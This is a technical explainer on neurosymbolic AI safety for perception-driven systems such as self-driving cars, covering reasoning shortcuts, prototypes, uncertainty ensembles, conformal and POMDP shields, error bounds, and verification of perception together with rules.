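Reconstruction adds a decoder, a network that must redraw the input from the symbols. The decoder can't do this if two different situations get the same symbols, so reconstruction excludes mappings that merge situations. For the car, six mappings remain, which only swap names among the three "stop" situations. Four of the six endanger the ambulance, a larger share than 15 of 27. Real street scenes are also hard to redraw, and Marconato and colleagues note that the decoder would need extra information, such as boxes or outlines around the objects.

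Contrastive learning has a similar effect without a decoder. It trains the network to give the same symbols to slightly altered copies of an image and different symbols to different images. This effect is not formally guaranteed, and the alterations must preserve the image's meaning. For example, a 6 can't be turned upside down because it would become a 9.

Once a network keeps the situations apart, a few labels are enough to correct the names. For the car, one labelled scene with a lone pedestrian reduces the six mappings to two, and one with a lone red light leaves only the intended mapping. Takemura and colleagues prove a general bound for one-to-one mappings. With k shortcuts and r possible names, identifying the right mapping takes at least

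log_r(k + 1)

labels, rounded up. Here k is 5 and r is 4, which gives two. In the worst case, people have to label every output on which the mappings disagree. Renaming can't repair a network that has merged two situations, because the information that distinguishes them is missing from its symbols.

Using separate networks for P and R restricts the possible mappings. If the network for P receives only the part of the image where a pedestrian might be, and the network for R receives only the traffic light, P cannot respond to a red light. Only the intended mapping then fits the labels. But finding those parts of the image requires boxes drawn by people or an object detector that already recognises pedestrians. This remedy also depends on the training data. If pedestrians appeared only at red lights, two mappings would fit the labels, and in one of them P would never be true.

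### Adding rules and prototypes in 2026

In July 2026, Takemura and Inoue tested how much additional rules help. Their networks learned the digits 0 to 4 from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three mappings fit these sums. The researchers then added 0 + 2 = 2, followed by 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 together. The table gives the percentage of digits that each system read correctly, averaged over ten runs. NeurASP combines neural networks with a logic solver.

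| System | 4 sums | 5 sums | 7 sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the network reads each image separately, the fifth sum already rules out every wrong mapping, so a system that fits all five sums must read the digits correctly. The low scores in the last two columns therefore suggest that training failed to fit the sums, rather than that the systems found another shortcut. Removing shortcuts from a task makes the right symbols the only solution, but it does not guarantee that training will find that solution.

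The comparison between systems is less certain. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is far below the 20% that guessing would give, which may indicate a problem in the setup. Takemura and Inoue's own rules, as printed, accept only a 2 followed by a 3 for the sum 5, which reveals more about the digits than the sum does. But NeurASP reached the same final score with an ordinary arithmetic rule.

Prototypes need far fewer labels than full annotation. A person labels one or a few examples of each symbol, and the network turns each image into a list of numbers. A symbol's prototype is the average of the lists for its labeled examples, and a new image gets the symbol whose prototype is nearest. According to Marconato and colleagues, work from 2025 proved that prototypes can remove as many shortcuts as full symbol labels if the images of each symbol form clearly separated clusters.

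Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, published in September, used one labelled image per symbol, along with altered copies of it. For a pair of digits labelled with the sum 10, their program takes pairs that add up to 10 from a prepared list. It scores each pair by how closely the images match the prototypes, then trains the network towards the pairs with the highest scores. They compared this with a similar search without prototypes, and with the 2025 method, which combines prototypes with the semantic loss:

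| Task | Measure | No prototypes | Prototypes and semantic loss | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even or odd digits | digits correct | 27% | 85% | 96% |
| Sums of even or odd digits | sums correct | 5% | 74% | 93% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | digits correct | 32% | 99% | 99% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | boards judged correctly | 76% | 91% | 90% |

Most of the improvement comes from the prototypes, which required ten labelled images for the sums and four for the Sudoku boards. The new search mainly makes training faster and removes the need to design a separate loss for each task. Its advantage on sums is uncertain because the 2025 method's results varied widely between runs.

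Prototypes work well for handwritten digits because most 3s look alike, but pedestrians vary more, from adults in raincoats to children on scooters, and may appear in the same image as a red light. Galván-López and colleagues leave real driving data for future work, and Marconato and colleagues report that neither prototypes nor full symbol labels have prevented all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

### Networks that express doubt

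When there are too few labels to settle what every symbol means, a network can still assign uncertain probabilities to the symbols that training left ambiguous. An ordinary network that has learned a shortcut is often confident about its wrong symbols. BEARS, a method from 2024, replaces it with an ensemble of five to ten networks, trained to get the actions right while interpreting the symbols differently from one another. One may label every hazard a red light and another may label every hazard a pedestrian. When the only hazard is a pedestrian, their average gives P and R a probability of 0.5 each, while the probability of at least one hazard stays at 1. The average remains confident about symbols that the data do settle, because the networks agree on those.

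This uncertainty could save the pedestrian in front of the ambulance, because a cautious shield would stop the vehicle with P at 0.5 instead of 0. But the ensemble's output is just as uncertain for a lone red light, so the same shield would stop the ambulance at every red light and make the emergency rule useless. Someone still has to provide labels to get both safety and usefulness. The uncertainty shows where labels are needed, and Marconato and colleagues report that asking people about the most uncertain symbols reduces the number required.

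Expressing this kind of doubt is impossible for many standard networks because they predict each symbol separately. Under this independence assumption, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities:

p(P, R) = p(P) × p(R)

Suppose the network should express "either a pedestrian or a red light, unsure which". It would have to give probability 0.5 to "pedestrian only" and 0.5 to "red light only". If it sets P and R to 0.5 separately, all four combinations get 0.25, including the clear road. The probability of stopping is then only

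1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

For a scene labelled "stop", training penalises the 0.25 shortfall from 1. The network can remove that shortfall only by making either P or R certain, even though the label does not indicate which hazard is present.

NeSyDM avoids this with a single diffusion model, which fills in the symbols over several steps. If it has already set P to false, it can use that to set R to true. Marconato and colleagues report that NeSyDM's confidence matches its accuracy at least as well as BEARS's confidence matches its own. The mixtures in semantic probabilistic layers can also represent such a choice, with one component for each hazard.

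### The dispute over independence

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues argued in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) that assuming symbols are independent biases training towards solutions that are certain about some of them. According to the 2026 overview, van Krieken and his co-authors proved in 2025 that, for most rules, this assumption also prevents a network from expressing uncertainty about the symbols affected by its shortcuts.

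In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) blame the lack of negative examples instead. They tested the 2024 paper's example, a traffic light that must not show red and green together. Each light was an image of a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and a separate network read each image. When every training pair obeyed the rule, the networks learned to report both lights as off, whatever the images showed. When training also included pairs labelled as breaking the rule, the networks recognised the individual lights almost perfectly.

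Examples that all satisfy a rule can teach a network very little. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* describes a network that sees images of three digits and has to read them so that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

However, the traffic-light experiment doesn't test whether an independent network can express uncertainty about a shortcut, because only the intended mapping fits the data. This is because a pair labelled as breaking the rule must have both lights on, and each network takes only its own light as input. By contrast, 27 mappings fit the car's training data, even though those data also contain both kinds of label, "stop" and "go". A safety rule that every output has to obey may have no negative examples at all.

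Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires have a stronger argument, which is that these systems can express dependence between symbols. A DeepProbLog program can build dependent symbols from independent random choices. For example, an engineer could add a hidden switch that is on with probability 0.5, a rule that makes P true when the switch is on, and another that makes R true when it is off. P and R then each have probability 0.5, and exactly one of them is true. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, from November 2026, similarly argues that independence is a modelling choice and that the results about shortcuts apply where an engineer has made that choice.

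The evidence suggests that the car's labels are ambiguous with or without the independence assumption, and that dropping the assumption does not teach the network what a pedestrian is. But it also suggests that a car that predicts P and R separately, with no hidden switch or mixture, can't represent uncertainty about them without also being uncertain whether it should stop.

### Can pretrained models supply the symbols?

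Vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of images and text, offer another source of symbols. An engineer can ask one whether an image contains a pedestrian and use the answer as P. This will probably help, because captions often distinguish people from traffic lights, so learning from them works somewhat like learning from symbol labels. The model also hasn't learned its symbols from the stopping rule, which treats the two hazards alike.

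The evidence so far is mixed. Marconato and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which such models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. They also describe symbol hallucination, in which a language model that has to invent both the symbols and a program that uses them can get most answers right even though the symbols do not match their names. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* makes the more general point that a system built on a pretrained model may inherit the model's misunderstandings along with its knowledge.

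If the engineer uses the model's answers as training labels, its errors become noise in those labels. If the engineer keeps training the model on only actions and the stopping rule, all 27 mappings fit the action labels again, and the model's good symbols may drift. Freezing the model prevents this drift.

Using a frozen model requires few or no symbol labels for training, but the model can still miss a pedestrian. To measure how often P is wrong, people still have to label a test set with enough scenes from the roads where the car will drive.

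## What can be guaranteed when perception makes mistakes?

Suppose that every symbol has its intended meaning, so that there are no reasoning shortcuts, but the perception network sometimes misreads one. If a constraint layer or a strict shield enforces the rule, the car can break it on the road only when at least one symbol in the rule is wrong. If all the symbols were right, the real situation would match an assignment that satisfies the rule. This gives a bound:

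P(rule broken in the world) ≤ P(at least one relevant symbol is wrong)

The action is also a symbol, so S is wrong if the car decides to stop but its brakes fail. The right-hand side is at most the sum of the symbols' error rates, whether or not the errors are related. If a rule has 40 symbols and each is wrong in 0.1% of scenes, the car breaks the rule in at most 4% of scenes.

An engineer can often tighten the bound. Under the stopping rule, a false alarm only makes the car stop unnecessarily, so only missed hazards can cause violations. Suppose the only hazards are red lights, which appear in one scene in five, and the network misses one red light in 200. The car then breaks the rule in at most 0.1% of scenes.

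The error rate has to count errors in the final symbols, because a layer that conditions all the symbols on the rule can make a correct symbol wrong.

People can also supply wrong symbols. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes a driverless Waymo car that stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and the investigators have not yet determined the cause. A rule to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals would not have prevented this if the symbol it checked came from the assistant's answer.

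### Sets that probably contain the truth

To use the bound, an engineer needs to know how often the symbols are wrong. The network's own probabilities may not be a reliable estimate of this. If the network assigns a 0.99 probability that the road is clear in scenes where it is clear only 90% of the time, a probabilistic logic shield that relies on this number will estimate the risk of continuing to drive as 1% when it is really 10%.

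Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to correct for this. It turns the network's probabilities into a set of possible situations that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. One version works as follows:

1. Collect n labelled scenes that the network did not see in training. These are the calibration examples.
2. Give each scene a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true situation.
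3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new scene, keep every situation whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration scenes and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If it is 0.85, the set keeps every situation with a probability of at least 0.15. In the stopping example, the network assigns a probability of 0.72 to a red light alone, 0.18 to a red light and a pedestrian, 0.08 to a clear road and 0.02 to a pedestrian alone. The set contains the first two situations, and the car has to stop in both.

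The guarantee requires the calibration scenes and the new scene to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The new scene's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with at least 90% probability. Bad probabilities from the network make the sets larger but do not invalidate the guarantee.

However, the 90% is an average over all scenes. If 5% of scenes have a red light, the sets could leave out every red light and still contain the truth 95% of the time. One remedy is to calibrate only on dangerous cases. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a shield meant to prevent spills, calibrating it only on recorded runs that ended in a spill.

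### The conformal shield

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines these sets with an ordinary shield that assumes perfect perception. The ordinary shield allows an action if the agent could afterwards keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps to at most λ. The conformal shield allows an action only if the ordinary shield allows it in every state in the predicted set. So whenever the set contains the true state, the ordinary shield would have allowed the same action with perfect perception.

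The researchers prove a bound for the ordinary shield. If the agent starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action, it reaches an unsafe state within n′ steps with probability at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n′

With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in their experiments, this bound is already 96% for 30 steps.

The paper has no such theorem for imperfect perception. The shield changes which states the agent visits, so calibration data from an unshielded agent may not be exchangeable with what the shielded agent sees. The paper suggests collecting new data with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leaves this for future work.

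In their experiments, a small wheeled robot stands in for an aircraft that has to follow the centreline of a taxiway. A network classifies each camera image into one of 15 states, which combine five positions and three headings. The researchers measured how often the network produced each set of states and then calculated what would happen over runs of up to 30 steps.

Compared with a shield that relied on the network's single best guess, the conformal shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. With 95% sets, the robot also completed more runs. With 99% and 99.5% sets, it often got stuck because no action was safe for every state in the set, so it completed fewer runs.

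### Keeping track of earlier observations

The conformal shield treats each image separately, but earlier images also contain information. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use it by modelling the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may not reveal it. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every action and observation. (*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) performs such updates with an image classifier, which avoids having to model the images themselves.)

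The update requires the probability of each observation in each state, such as how often the network reports green when the light is red. Scarbro and Mangal estimate a range for each of these probabilities with Clopper–Pearson intervals, whose stated confidence holds for any sample size. If the network never reports green in 1,000 images of red lights, the 95% interval for that error's probability is 0 to 0.37%.

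All the intervals have to be right at once. The taxiing task has 16 states, including one for failure, and 16 observations, so there are 256 intervals. If the 5% error permitted at 95% confidence is divided equally among them, each can have only about a 0.02% chance of being wrong. This widens the interval in the example to 0.92%.

Because the probabilities are ranges, the agent has a set of possible beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal give a two-state example that also works for a traffic light. Suppose that the car's belief that the light is green lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The network reports green with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the light is green and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is red. After a report of green, the lowest possible belief is

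0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

and the highest is 0.871. The shield uses the lowest. It allows the car to go only if going is safe with probability at least β under every belief in the set. With β = 0.95, the car needs six reports of green in a row, assuming that the light doesn't change in the meantime.

In larger models the exact set of beliefs quickly becomes too complicated, so the shield computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. Using the larger set can block safe actions but can't let through an action that fails the test.

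The main theorem gives a guarantee about the true states. With the chosen confidence in the intervals, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)^H

Here γ is the lowest probability that an action approved by the perfect-perception shield keeps the agent in the safe region. The theorem also assumes that the engineer knows exactly how actions change the state.

### The price in completed runs

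Scarbro and Mangal tested their shield on the taxiing task with error data from a real taxiing network, and then compared it with the conformal shield on data from the simulated robot. Each run lasted up to 20 steps. The table shows the setting with the fewest failures for each shield, plus the conformal setting that completed the most runs:

| Perception data | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
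|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing network | Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Taxiing network | Single belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing network | Set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Simulated robot | Conformal, 99.5% sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Simulated robot | Conformal, 95% sets | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Simulated robot | Single belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Simulated robot | Set of beliefs | 32% | 46% | 22% |

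None of these results would be acceptable for a real aircraft. The two shields with the fewest failures had so few because they blocked nearly every run. Tracking a set of beliefs led to fewer failures than tracking a single belief, but on the robot data it also left far more runs stuck. Getting stuck matters less for an aircraft on a taxiway, which can stop and call an operator, than for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, which cannot stop safely.

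The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than the shield's measured performance. In these tasks γ is 1, so with β = 0.95 the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95^20, or 36%. On the taxiing network's data, 66% of runs at this setting avoided failure. To guarantee 99%, β would have to be about 0.9995, which would block many more actions.

Results on other tasks depended on how much each observation revealed. In a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, observations nearly identify the state. Every shield that could be used there completed at least 97% of runs, and no runs got stuck. In a grid world with only three observations for 50 states, the shield using a set of beliefs failed in 5.5% of runs but got stuck in 80.5%. That shield was too slow for the largest task, which has 344 states. In taxiing, it took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 9 microseconds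 for the shield using a single belief.

### A small risk, repeated

If a perception network misses a hazard in 1% of steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A car that makes ten decisions a second goes through 100 steps in ten seconds.

By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step. This holds even though errors in successive images are rarely independent. An engineer can therefore keep the chance of any miss over 100 steps to at most 1% by limiting the chance at each step to 0.01%.

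Conformal prediction needs a lot of labelled data to guarantee a very low error rate. With n labelled examples and α = 0.0001, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × 0.9999, rounded up, when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. If n is below 9,999, that position is greater than n, so the set has to include every possible situation. With 9,999 examples, the threshold is the highest score, so one strange image can make every set large. Keeping the risk to 1% for an hour of driving, or 36,000 steps, would take about 3.6 million examples.

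Another option is to treat a whole run as one example and score it by its worst step. Only the runs then have to be exchangeable, so images within a run can be related in any way. A 1% limit requires at least 99 runs, so at 100 steps each, people still have to label at least 9,900 scenes.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) offers a different guarantee for networks that predict how a scene will develop. Its method adjusts an error margin during the run and bounds the fraction of steps at which the prediction error exceeds that margin. This is useful for deciding when to be cautious, but a 1% bound still allows ten such steps in 1,000, and all ten could occur at the same junction.

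### When conditions change

All these bounds depend on the data resembling what the car encounters on the road. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two ways this can fail. In one, a new policy or shield takes the agent into different states, for example by bringing the car to junctions more often. This can break exchangeability, but it doesn't affect their intervals, which describe how the network performs in each state.

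The network's error rates in a given state can also change, for instance because of fog. The intervals cover this only if the new error rates happen to fall inside them. They account only for the limited size of the sample, so they get narrower as engineers collect more data, even if all of it comes from sunny days. If the network made no errors on 100,000 images of red lights in clear weather, the interval would be very narrow but could be far from the error rate in fog.

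*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports that cars in a driving simulator were safe in all 54 test scenarios with perfect perception, but in only nine with a learned perception network. The researchers added a program that corrects the network's estimates at run time, using recorded data to work out which true states could have produced each estimate. The corrections made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In the other 12, the true state was at some point outside the set of possible states the program had computed, so the safety theorem did not apply.

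An attacker can cause larger errors by choosing the inputs. Scarbro and Mangal also searched for the most harmful observation probabilities within their intervals, but an attacker who puts a sticker on a traffic sign could push these probabilities outside the intervals.

### Errors that repeat

Related errors undermine methods that combine several observations, though the union bound still holds. In the traffic-light example, six reports of green raised the lowest belief from 0.4 to 0.95. If sun glare caused the first wrong report, it will probably cause the next five too. The six reports then provide hardly more evidence than one, which would raise the lowest belief to only 0.538.

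Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied this problem for reward machines, the automata that issue an agent's rewards. One of their tasks involves a robot that has to bring gold to a depot but can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. Suppose it digs k times at a spot that it thinks has a 30% chance of containing gold. If it treats the digs as independent, its belief that it has found gold becomes

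1 − 0.7^k

which is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The real probability stays at 30%, because every dig at the same spot yields the same metal. Agents trained with this calculation dug at one spot again and again. The same assumption caused the earlier automaton to lose track of a red light while a truck hid it.

Ignoring the uncertainty also led to rule violations. In a simulated driving task, an agent that used only the most likely value of each symbol often reversed through red lights to save time. Its camera faced forward, so it couldn't see the traffic light when it reversed into the junction.

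Li and colleagues got the best results by training a network to predict the reward machine's current state from the whole history, so that it could learn which errors tend to occur together. Agents with this network did nearly as well as agents that received the true symbols. However, training the network requires histories labelled with the machine's true states, and they warn that it may be inaccurate for transitions that rarely occur in the data. Violations of a safety rule are often rare in the data.

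*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method that learns the reward machine itself from noisy symbols. It calculates how likely an event is given the sensor's output, which matters when events are rare. If an event occurs in 1% of steps and the sensor is right 95% of the time, there is only a 16% chance that the event occurred when the sensor reports it.

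Prob-IRM searches for a simple reward machine that fits the more certain histories, and learns a new one when the agent's experience appears to contradict the current one. Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods with handwritten reward machines and better than recurrent networks.

### Verifying perception and rule together

A compiled rule consists of additions, subtractions and multiplications, so a program can attach it to the perception network and verify the two as one network. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* to check whether small changes to an image could make the system break a rule. Unlike a statistical test, verification covers every change up to a given size, including any an attacker might choose.

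The verifier calculates a range for each network output and passes the ranges through the circuit. In the stopping example, suppose that small changes to the image can move the probability of a pedestrian between 0.1 and 0.3, of a red light between 0.85 and 0.95, and of stopping between 0.6 and 0.8. The probability that the rule holds is lowest when both hazards are most likely and stopping is least likely:

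0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.614

The highest value is 0.827. The highest and lowest values each occur when every input is at one end of its range, but with n inputs there are 2^n such combinations. Manginas and colleagues show that finding the exact range is NP-hard even for a compiled rule.

They therefore use a faster method that calculates a range at each node separately. It ignores that "stop" and "not stop" must add up to 1, so it gives the wider range of 0.607 to 0.854. The true range always lies inside the calculated one, so the method never certifies an unstable image, but it can fail to certify a stable one. In tests on sums of five handwritten digits, it certified 76.7% of examples, compared with 78.3% when a solver handled the circuit exactly.

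The researchers also tested the method on road scenes from ROAD-R. One network detected red lights and cars in front, and another chose between braking and accelerating. The rule required the car to brake for either hazard. An image counted as robust if the rule's probability stayed above 0.5 for every permitted change:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Images certified as robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
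| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can record is about 0.004, and the method certified no images even for changes a quarter of that size. The ranges become very loose as they pass through the networks, so this result doesn't show that such tiny changes would make the car break the rule. Manginas and colleagues expect better results from methods that compute tighter ranges and from networks trained to be easy to verify.

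A certificate also covers only the symbols the networks output, so an image can count as robust even if one network misses a red light and the other accelerates.

*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda, concludes that verification still has difficulty connecting neural perception, symbolic reasoning and whole-system behaviour. It recommends proving guarantees for each component under stated assumptions and then combining them. For the car, the assumption about perception would be a limit on how often it misses red lights. Engineers would have to support that limit with measurements, because nobody has formally defined a red light in terms of pixels.
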